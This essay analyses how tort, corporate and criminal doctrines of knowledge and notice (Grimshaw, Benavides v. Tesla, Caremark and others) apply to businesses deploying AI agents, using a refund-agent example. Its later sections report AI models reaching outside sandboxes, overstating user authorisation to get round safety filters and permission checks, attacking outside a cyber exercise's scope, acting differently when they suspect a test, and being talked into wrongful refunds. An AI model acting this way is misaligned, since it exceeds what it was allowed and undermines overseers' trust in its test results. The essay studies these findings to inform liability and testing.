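Imputation treats an employee's knowledge as the company's own. The leading American case is *New York Central v. United States* (1909). The railroad's traffic managers had broken federal law by refunding part of sugar refiners' shipping charges, and the company argued that a corporation could not commit a crime. The Supreme Court disagreed, seeing no good reason why a corporation should not be held responsible for the knowledge and purposes of employees acting within their authority.

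Civil courts use the same idea, with limits. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an employee's knowledge counts as the company's only if it matters to that employee's duties. If the online marketplace's refunds manager learns that its AI agent is paying buyers who have returned nothing, the law treats the marketplace as knowing it too, but probably not if a delivery driver hears it from a friend. The company is also not treated as knowing what an employee knows when that employee acts against it purely for personal gain, such as a refunds manager who takes bribes to keep quiet. However, the company cannot use this exception against outsiders who dealt with it in good faith.

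Imputation works only if one employee knew enough, but in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) an appeals court let jurors combine what several employees knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that if different employees each knew part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The appeal judges approved this instruction because companies divide knowledge among their staff. *Operational Agency*, an article on liability for AI (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), quotes their conclusion that "the aggregate of those components constitutes the corporation's knowledge".

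Critics object that this attributes to a company a guilty mind that no person had. Suppose a support clerk at the marketplace knows that sellers are complaining, a warehouse supervisor knows that few goods are coming back, and an engineer knows that the agent can pay refunds without a receipt. None of them has done anything dishonest, and nobody has put the facts together. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove knowing fraud by combining what different employees knew, in a suit against a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, over undisclosed conflicts of interest. The court thought that collective knowledge would make the company liable for a loose kind of constructive knowledge when the statute required more. Even in Bank of New England, the crime required wilfulness, and the judges looked for that in the bank's flagrant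 indifference to its duties.

The objection is strong for deceit and other wrongs that require dishonesty, but much weaker for negligence, where the sellers would not have to prove that anyone was dishonest. The ICTY also combined many small facts when it found that Krnojelac had reason to know about torture, but he knew all of them himself.

If a company keeps facts apart on purpose, the doctrine of wilful blindness may apply. In *Global-Tech*, a civil case, the Supreme Court decided what Pentalpha knew by examining the conduct of one person, its chief executive, John Sham. Sham held US patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually carry no US patent markings, yet he had the company copy a fryer bought in Hong Kong. Justice Kennedy dissented, objecting that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not substitute one for the other. The majority's test is hard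 to meet in a large organisation, because a claimant usually has to find a particular person who believed there was a problem and avoided confirming it. A company whose departments simply don't share information is careless, but probably not wilfully blind.

### Ford's crash tests

A company's own test results can be better evidence of what it knew than anyone's memory. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Before the model went on sale, Ford had run rear-impact tests at about twenty miles an hour, and the fuel tanks had leaked. There was evidence that changes costing about $15 a car would have made the tank much safer.

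In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a state appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The jury had awarded $125 million, but the trial judge reduced it. Ford had sold the car even though crash tests had shown the company that fairly slow collisions could kill or seriously injure the people inside.

Mukherjee and Chang cite *Grimshaw* for Ford's famous internal cost-benefit analyses. The company's crash tests seem to be better proof of notice because they reproduced the kind of accident that injured Grimshaw, at similar speeds. Ford's own engineers had produced the results, so nobody had to prove that the company received them. Courts have also accepted other kinds of internal research. In *Toole v. Baxter Healthcare* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer's internal study of breast implant risks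 was admissible on the issue of notice.

### Earlier crashes and *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most important recent case about warnings and an automated system concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Fortune (2025) reports that McGee settled a separate claim against him. The case against Tesla went to trial in July 2025 on claims that it had designed Autopilot defectively and failed to warn drivers.

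Tesla wanted to keep evidence of other crashes out of the trial. Such evidence can prejudice jurors, so federal courts in Florida admit it to show a design defect only if the accidents were substantially similar and recent enough, and if the evidence is more useful than prejudicial. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed evidence of three crashes from the previous three years (*Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents*, 2025). The drivers in all three were using Autopilot and not paying attention, including one who was asleep and another who was watching a film.

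Tesla replied that McGee, unlike the other drivers, had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, and said that his use of the accelerator had overridden the automatic braking. Bloom let the jury decide how much these differences mattered. One of the alleged defects was that Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop watching the road, and the position of McGee's foot had little bearing on that allegation.

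The plaintiffs also wanted to use 229 other crashes. Bloom refused because they had not said which crashes came before McGee's. She partly changed her mind a week later in the *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025). A report by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, described 211 of these crashes, all frontal collisions. Courts relax the similarity requirement when a claimant uses other accidents only to prove notice, so Bloom admitted the ones that happened before April 2019 as evidence of notice. The circumstances could differ from McGee's, but the defect had to be substantially similar.

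The relaxed test makes sense, because an accident can warn a company about a fault without proving that the fault caused the next accident. The ICTY judges compared incidents in a similar way when they asked whether looting around Ovnak had put Kubura on notice of looting in Vareš. But to show that the crashes shared a defect, Bloom relied partly on a report that Tesla filed in 2023, which said that the problem of inattentive drivers applied to every model with Autopilot. The report is evidence that the crashes were alike, but it doesn't establish what Tesla understood in 2019 or when it heard about each crash, and the ICTY judges would have wanted to know both.

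A footnote in the second order may be the part of the case that matters most for AI agents. Tesla argued about what it knew when it sold cars, but Bloom thought that warnings which arrived after McGee bought his car could also be relevant, because Tesla could in theory have updated how Autopilot monitored drivers at almost any time before the crash. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that can update a hosted model, or a deployer that can change its agent's permissions in minutes.

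In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla has to pay $242.57 million, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. The estate of Benavides Leon gets $19.47 million in compensation, Angulo gets $23.1 million, and they share $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that evidence of dissimilar accidents had prejudiced the jury. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

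Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

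The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers about a danger as obvious as distraction. The Chamber also fears that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if including one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

The argument about obvious danger doesn't address part of the claim. Drivers know they shouldn't look away from the road, but the earlier crashes were evidence that Autopilot made them more likely to do it, and Tesla was in a much better position to notice that pattern. The punitive damages look more vulnerable, because earlier in 2025 a Florida state appeals court refused to allow a claim for them over one of the same three crashes, in which Jeremy Banner died.

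Even if the verdict survives, it will not show how many similar crashes amount to notice. Jurors didn't have to explain how much weight they gave those crashes, and they already knew the outcome. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

### The monkey, the bull and the dog

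The common law has long held owners liable for animals they know to be dangerous. In *May v. Burdett* (1846), an English court held a man liable for a bite from a monkey that he knew was inclined to attack people. The victim didn't have to prove that he had been careless with it. Under the modern American version, in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable if they know or have reason to know that it has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind, and that tendency causes the injury. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable even without such notice, because wild animals are commonly known to be dangerous.

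Notice has a harsher effect under the animal rule than in negligence. A company that learns of a fault can normally avoid liability for negligence by taking reasonable care, but an owner who knows that their dog bites has to pay for the injuries even after taking care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The animal rule would be a compromise between negligence and strict liability for every failure. A marketplace that kept using its agent after learning that it skipped the check on returns would have to pay for all the wrongful refunds that followed, but it would not be strictly liable for an unrelated failure that nobody had reason to expect.

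Deciding what counts as abnormal for an AI agent is harder. If every agent on the market sometimes disobeys instructions, a court could treat that as normal behaviour, like a dog jumping up at visitors, and the rule would not apply. Or it could class all AI agents as inherently dangerous, like tigers.

The rule can also be too lenient if it is the only one. In *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006), New York's highest court rejected a carpenter's claim against the owner of a dairy bull that had injured him, because the bull had never threatened anyone before. The owner's alleged carelessness made no difference. In 2025, in a case about a dog that bit a postal worker, the same court changed its position and allowed victims to sue for negligence as well.

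### When a company has to look

Negligence can require a business to find things out before anyone has warned it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat crews without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The owner was liable because its crews could easily have received a warning but did not.

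Manufacturers have a more explicit duty. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge and skill of an expert. The *Restatement*'s rules on product liability, which Mukherjee and Chang quote, treat a seller as having "knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal".

Under both civil law and the ICTY's rule, it matters how similar the earlier events were and whether information about them reached the defendant. The biggest difference is that a company, unlike a commander at the ICTY, can be at fault for never arranging to be warned. In that respect, negligence is closer to the Rome Statute's standard for military commanders.

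A deployer that only uses an agent is more like the tug owner than the asbestos manufacturer, because it does not make or sell the agent. Its duty to look would depend on what a careful business would check before giving that agent that job. For the marketplace, this might mean running a few hundred test orders through the agent and then comparing refunds with returns each week, but it would hardly mean researching how the model works.

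### Red flags in the boardroom

Directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee a company, but the standard is much more forgiving than negligence. Most of this law comes from Delaware, where many large American corporations are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. In approving a modest settlement, the court explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach their duty if they don't try to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it.

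In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to their complaint, managers had received positive tests for listeria, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about such problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed despite the directors' ignorance, because food safety was essential to an ice cream company and they had allegedly made no effort to learn about it.

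The *Boeing* decision (2021) involved software on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and that it treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. A Delaware judge held that the first crash was a red flag about the software and that, on the facts alleged, the board had ignored it. The case later settled for $237.5 million.

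Delaware law thus recognises both duties of the pilot in Robinson's example, to turn on the warning lights and to respond to them. But shareholders who sue have to prove bad faith, and a mediocre reporting system usually isn't enough. Any money they recover normally goes to the company, so the marketplace's sellers would get nothing. The cases still suggest that if a business depends on agents that handle customers' money, its board should ask for regular reports on what those agents get wrong. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that senior officers have oversight duties too. Officers are more likely than directors to see the first complaints.

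### What the system could predict

Under all these rules, courts look for knowledge in people and their records. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look at the AI system as well. Their proposal, Operational Agency, treats a system's goals as evidence of its makers' intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were. Liability stays with the people and companies behind the system, which does not become a legal person.

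On this view, a developer cannot credibly call an outcome unforeseeable if its own system could have predicted it. One source of foresight is the "embedded knowledge" in the training data, so a developer that trains a model on documents describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of that risk. Another is the assessments a system generates as it runs, such as confidence scores and logged warnings, which Mukherjee and Chang compare to a drug company's clinical data. They think a developer that ignores these assessments is arguably in a weaker position than the owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, because the developer already has the warnings, whereas the owner had failed to obtain the means of knowing.

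The argument about logs is persuasive and hardly needs a new theory. If the refund agent records that it found no return receipt and then pays the buyer anyway, that record is much like an unread report at a commander's headquarters. A court would still have to ask whether anyone could reasonably have picked out that record, since a busy agent may log thousands of entries a day and many of its warnings may be false alarms.

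Embedded knowledge is much harder to defend. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A current language model could easily have generated a warning beforehand that an agent might overspend, because its training data covers almost every kind of mistake people make. If that ability counted as the developer's knowledge, the developer would have constructive knowledge of nearly every failure, which would amount to strict liability. Mukherjee and Chang concede that courts have yet to work out the precise limits of this imputation.

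Yao considers a similar argument, that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class even when nobody can foresee a particular one. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't help a court divide fault between the developer, the deployer and the user, because all of them could have foreseen that something might go wrong.

A test based on prediction also favours developers whose systems predict badly. In October 2023 a Cruise self-driving car dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software failed to recognise that the person was pinned under the car and pulled over as usual. The software's predictions would have helped Cruise under such a test, because they contained no warning of the harm. A claimant would do better to argue that a careful developer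 would have tested what the car did after hitting someone.

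## When should a test result count as notice?

Ford's crash tests were a fairly simple warning, because a second Pinto would probably leak in much the same way as the first. An AI agent can complete a task correctly nine times and fail the tenth with the same model and instructions. Testers therefore usually report a failure rate. Whether that rate puts a deployer on notice depends on what the testers asked the agent to do, what tools it had, and how often the deployer will run it.

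A score from one attempt at each task can hide this unreliability. Suppose the online marketplace from earlier sections tests its refund agent on 100 complaints, and the agent has a 97% chance of handling each one correctly on any try. With one try at each complaint, it would score about 97%. If the marketplace ran every complaint five times and counted only those the agent handled correctly each time, the score would fall to about 86%. The marketplace needs an agent that gets ordinary refunds right every time, and it can't tell from a single-try average whether it has one.

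### Rare failures and many runs

Suppose the marketplace's agent wrongly refunds one complaint in a thousand, and the marketplace handles 5,000 complaints a month. If p is the chance of failure in one run, the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Here, the chance of at least one wrongful refund in a month is about 99.3%. On average, the agent would make five wrongful refunds a month.

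If the marketplace tests the agent before launch and sees no failures in n runs, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate reasonably consistent with that record is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 5%. This "95% upper bound" is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would produce such a record only about one time in twenty. At a 1% failure rate, the marketplace would pay fifty wrongful refunds a month.

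| Failure rate per run | Chance of a failure in 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 5,000 runs | Clean test runs needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% | about 30,000 |

These figures assume that every run has the same chance of failure and that the runs are independent. The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1% to 2%.

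Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A failure rate of 0.1% might mean that any complaint has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, or that the agent always mishandles one unusual kind of complaint, such as an order returned in two parcels, which makes up a thousandth of the total. In the second case, the marketplace could run a single-parcel return through the agent three thousand times without detecting the fault. Once buyers noticed the fault, the wrongful refunds would come in clusters.

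A manager who knows the agent's error rate and how many refunds it handles is practically certain that some seller will lose money. That looks like knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*, but it would be odd to treat it as a guilty state of mind, because every large business knows that its staff will make some mistakes. The manager still has notice of a predictable loss, so the marketplace should be able to show how it responded, for example by comparing refunds with returns each week and repaying the sellers.

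### Tests built to tempt the model

This arithmetic works only if the rate comes from the right kind of test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests whether they stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, when the sandbox was deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

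A marketplace that multiplied 3.1% by its 5,000 monthly complaints would expect 155 such acts a month, and that estimate would almost certainly be wrong. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains how Anthropic builds the test scenarios. The model gets a routine task in a sandbox with a weakness, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, adds that there were more than 1,700 scenarios, that the task wording could include pressure such as urgency, and that the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. No scenario gave the model permission to use what was outside the sandbox.

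The 3.1% is therefore a conditional rate, measuring how often the model oversteps when the sandbox has a gap and there is something useful beyond it. To estimate a rate for ordinary work, the marketplace would have to multiply it by the share of tasks in which those conditions arise, then add the rate of any failures that happen without them. If the conditions arise in one complaint in 10,000, the model would overstep in those conditions about once every five years. If an employee has left a working password in a folder that the agent reads for every complaint, the figure could be much closer to 155 times a month.

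Only the deployer can find out which of these describes its own systems. A test that tempts an agent to misbehave is therefore a useful warning, even though its failure rate doesn't carry over to other systems, because it identifies conditions the deployer can look for. PocketOS had left a powerful token in an unrelated file, and a deployer that has read about Siren has good reason to search for similar tokens.

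What the testers counted also matters. According to 杨, Anthropic separately measures reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unauthorised use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. That rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Pogorelec's 3.1% probably counts any use, authorised or not. A hospital whose agent must never open the wrong patient's file should look at how often the model reaches outside the sandbox, because reaching is already the harm.

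O'Rahilly and Kaviani also report that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside it up to 96% less often. According to 杨, Anthropic cautioned that the results are not real-world probabilities and that such measures do not replace repairing the sandbox. Even so, a deployer that learns at the same time of a danger and a simple way to reduce it will find it hard to justify doing nothing.

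### What a system card tells a deployer

Most deployers will first see results like these in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's tested abilities, failures and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. These are two versions of the same model: Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users.

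Suppose the marketplace runs its agent on Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that this model is somewhat more likely than the earlier Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. This matters for refunds because a dishonest buyer may well write that a manager has already approved the payment. Fable's extra safeguards concern other subjects, so they probably don't remove the tendency.

When Anthropic monitored its own internal use, it also found the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. All this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Because that rate comes from real work, it is a better guide to ordinary use than a rate from a test designed to tempt the model. But a completion is usually a single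 response, and an agent may need many for one task. At 0.01% per completion, a task with fifty completions would include such a failure about 0.5% of the time if the failures were independent. The rate may also be different in a complaints department, where the work is very different from that of Anthropic's staff.

A system card describes a model, whereas the marketplace deploys an agent with its own instructions, payment tool and refund limit, none of which the developer has tested. The card can therefore show a tendency, but it can seldom show that a particular agent will fail. A marketplace that reads it is in a similar position to the commander in the Čelebići judges' example, who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or have been drinking. He doesn't know what they will do, but he has a reason to check before he sends them out.

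### What an outside evaluator adds

An evaluator that doesn't sell the model has less reason to play down its faults, but deployers still have to ask what the evaluator was trying to find out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find the limits of the model's abilities, and could not put an upper bound on them with those tasks. That result gives deployers no warning about problems with refunds. METR also saw the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. This is closer to the marketplace's problem, but hardly more specific than the common knowledge that agents make mistakes.

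The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got a much more specific result when it gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The marketplace can't apply these numbers to refunds, but they would give a very clear warning to a security firm that planned to let Mythos 5 probe its clients' networks under similar conditions.

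Outside reviewers sometimes assess a developer's reasoning instead of its model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also described their own review as "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

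Wrongful refunds are not a catastrophe, so this review does not put the marketplace on notice of them. But it does weaken the excuse that the developer rated the risk as low, because a deployer now has reason to know that the rating did not rest on proof that the model behaves well. The Tokyo tribunal took a similar view of officials who, after frequent reports of crimes, relied on assurances from the people running the prison camps.

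Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and because of these they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A deployer could not have known that before October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of such a report get the conclusions without the facts they would need to compare them with their own agent. A court should therefore assume that deployers knew what was in the published version, and that the developer knew what was in the full one.

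### The deployer's own tests

A test that the deployer runs itself, with its own instructions, tools and permissions, most closely matches real use. Suppose the marketplace puts 400 test complaints through its refund agent and finds four wrongful refunds. The best estimate of the failure rate is 1%, and the plausible range is roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. At 5,000 complaints a month, that means about 15 to 125 wrongful refunds. This estimate is precise enough for the marketplace to see that it should fix something before launch, and after the test it has actual knowledge that its agent makes the mistake.

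Such a test can still mislead, because employees tend to write tidy, honest complaints, while real buyers leave out order numbers, change their story and sometimes lie. If none of the 400 complaints contains a lie, the test provides no evidence about how the agent treats buyers who lie. The marketplace should record what it tested as well as the score, or a manager may later assume that "no failures in 400 runs" covers cases nobody tried.

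### One success by a red team

Red-teamers look for failures on purpose, so their results are even harder to turn into a rate. A tester hired by the marketplace might spend a day arguing with the agent and once get it to refund goods that were never returned. This would prove that the failure is possible, but dividing one success by the number of attempts wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the tester adapted each attempt to the last.

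That may be enough to matter, because a dishonest buyer can also choose how often to try. If a trick works one time in fifty, a buyer who tries it fifty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one refund. A buyer who finds a reliable trick can share it with others.

The sensible response is to repeat the attempt, which probably takes an afternoon. If the same messages produce a wrongful refund in twelve of the next twenty runs, the marketplace has confirmed a fault. If they produce none, the failure rate could still be about one in seven. An unreplicated success should therefore count as notice in the sense the ICTY judges used, as information that calls for inquiry, even though it is weak proof that the agent is unsafe.

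How severe a finding is for a deployer determines whether it can investigate before restricting its agent. One of Anthropic's testing partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity but still published it. A deployer whose agent handles public documents could reasonably note the incident and run a few checks, but a bank whose agent works next to customers' account files should restrict the agent first and then investigate.

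### What turns a result into notice

The most important consideration is whether the tested weakness could cause similar harm with the tools and permissions the deployer has given its agent. The setting of the test matters less. A model that acts on false claims of authority in a simulated office is likely to do so in a complaints department too. Judge Bloom reasoned similarly about notice in *Benavides*, where the circumstances of earlier crashes could differ as long as the defect was substantially similar. By contrast, a finding that a model leaves its sandbox to find passwords should carry little weight as notice to a deployer whose agent can only draft replies for an employee to send.

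The result should also concern the version of the model that the deployer uses, or one similar enough that it probably has the same fault. The result is stronger evidence if it has been replicated, particularly by a different team. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created AISI's cybersecurity exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked people outside the task there too. It found similar results in models from other providers, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A security firm that uses a competing model therefore can't dismiss the finding as Anthropic's problem.

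Less evidence should be required when the possible harm is severe. A 0.1% rate of wrongful refunds of $30 each costs the marketplace's sellers about $150 a month, and the marketplace can pay them back. Almost no one would accept an agent that deletes a live database as often. The ICTY judges hinted at this principle in Strugar's case but didn't make it a rule. Deployers have a stronger reason to adopt such a rule than commanders did, because they can often remove a dangerous permission within minutes and restore it if the warning turns out to be wrong.

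Finally, the result must have reached someone who could restrict the agent, or whose job was to tell such a person. A finding that stays with the developer is not notice to the deployer. If the finding reaches the marketplace's engineers, and testing the agent is part of their work, the marketplace has notice even if they never tell the managers. If the marketplace has given nobody the job of reporting such results, it should not benefit from that omission. But its fault is then that it failed to arrange for warnings, and a claimant would have to rely on a "should have known" standard.

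These considerations should help decide how much the deployer must do, and they need not all be met. The finding about unverifiable claims of authorisation came from Anthropic's audit and did not involve anyone's refund system, so it should oblige the marketplace to run some test complaints in which buyers falsely claim approval. If the agent pays several of them, the marketplace has a result from its own system about the exact harm its sellers would suffer. It would then have to require an employee's approval for refunds without a return receipt, or stop the agent from paying them.

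### A warning deep in a long document

Developers publish far more than most deployers will read. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the sandbox incident and the permission failures in the opening summary, with the details more than ninety pages later. The results in the next version's card are harder to find. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's guide to that card, lists the sandbox results under section 6.5.1 and AISI's tests under section 6.5.7.

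At the ICTY, a commander could not escape responsibility by leaving a report unread, but that rule concerned reports about his own troops that were available to him. A system card is a public document that covers everything from biology to election questions. Treating a small shop as knowing all of it would produce the unfairness that Robinson saw in treating a commander as knowing the contents of a report he had no reasonable chance to read.

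A fair rule would treat the deployer as knowing the summary of the card for the model it chose, and any section whose heading clearly matches what its agent does. A company that gives an agent access to its files should read about sandbox escapes, for example, but need not read about protein design. How much more a court expects should depend on the deployer's size and the harm its agent could do. A deployer would also struggle to argue that it had no means of searching a long card, because it could use an AI agent to search it.

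The developer should not be able to discharge its own responsibility with a sentence on page 96 of a model's card. It knows which customers use which version, and it can write to them. A direct message that a model tends to accept false claims of authority would be much better notice than the same words in the card, and would prevent most disputes about whether the deployer had read them.

Courts will have to check which text was online at the time. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later. The corrections were minor and included changing "Mythos" to "Fable" in several charts. But a deployer that relied on a mistaken figure before Anthropic corrected it should not lose its defence because the current version is right.

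### A clean result from a model that suspects a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has worked out that it is in one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspecting a test need not change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audit. Reviewers with tools for inspecting the model's internal workings looked for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. They found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

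cheema objects that the system card contains little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. That is the number a deployer needs. Without it, nobody can tell how far to discount a good score. Anthropic and AISI themselves disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the cybersecurity exercise, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The explanation could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

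Suppose, as a worst case, that a deployer sees no failures in 300 runs, but the model suspected a test in 96% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other twelve runs are then evidence of its ordinary conduct, and twelve clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%, compared with 1% for 300 clean runs. This is probably too pessimistic for refunds, because AISI's figure comes from alignment tests and a routine complaint may arouse less suspicion.

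Bad results do not lose their value in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is a good reason to reject a deployer's argument that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

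A clean test should therefore count as evidence that the deployer took care, but not excuse it from watching the agent at work. The marketplace can start by letting the agent recommend refunds on real complaints while employees make the payments. Later it can compare the payment ledger with the warehouse's record of returns. Neither check depends on how the model assesses its situation or on whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its decision.

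### A result from before an update

Developers replace models every few months, and an updated model can behave better or worse than an old test result suggests. The sandbox figures fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But newer models are not better at everything. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved somewhat better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5.

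Suppose the marketplace tested its agent thoroughly on Opus 5, found no wrongful refunds, and then moved to Fable 5.1. The change of model is itself a reason to test again. Anthropic has also given the marketplace a more specific reason by publishing that Fable 5.1 is worse than Opus 5 in how readily it believes claims of authorisation. A deployer that doesn't retest after changing models should not be able to rely on its earlier results.

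An old failure should be harder to discard than an old success. If the agent paid wrongful refunds on the previous version, the marketplace should assume that it still does until someone has repeated the test. Treating bad results more strictly is justified, though it may look unfair to deployers, because the deployer already has the test that exposed the fault and can usually rerun it cheaply, while the sellers would lose money if the deployer guessed wrong. Enough clean runs on the new version would end the assumption, and the number needed depends on how often the old version failed. If the old version failed in one run out of ten, thirty clean runs would be fairly good evidence of improvement. If it failed in one out of a thousand, the marketplace would need about three thousand.

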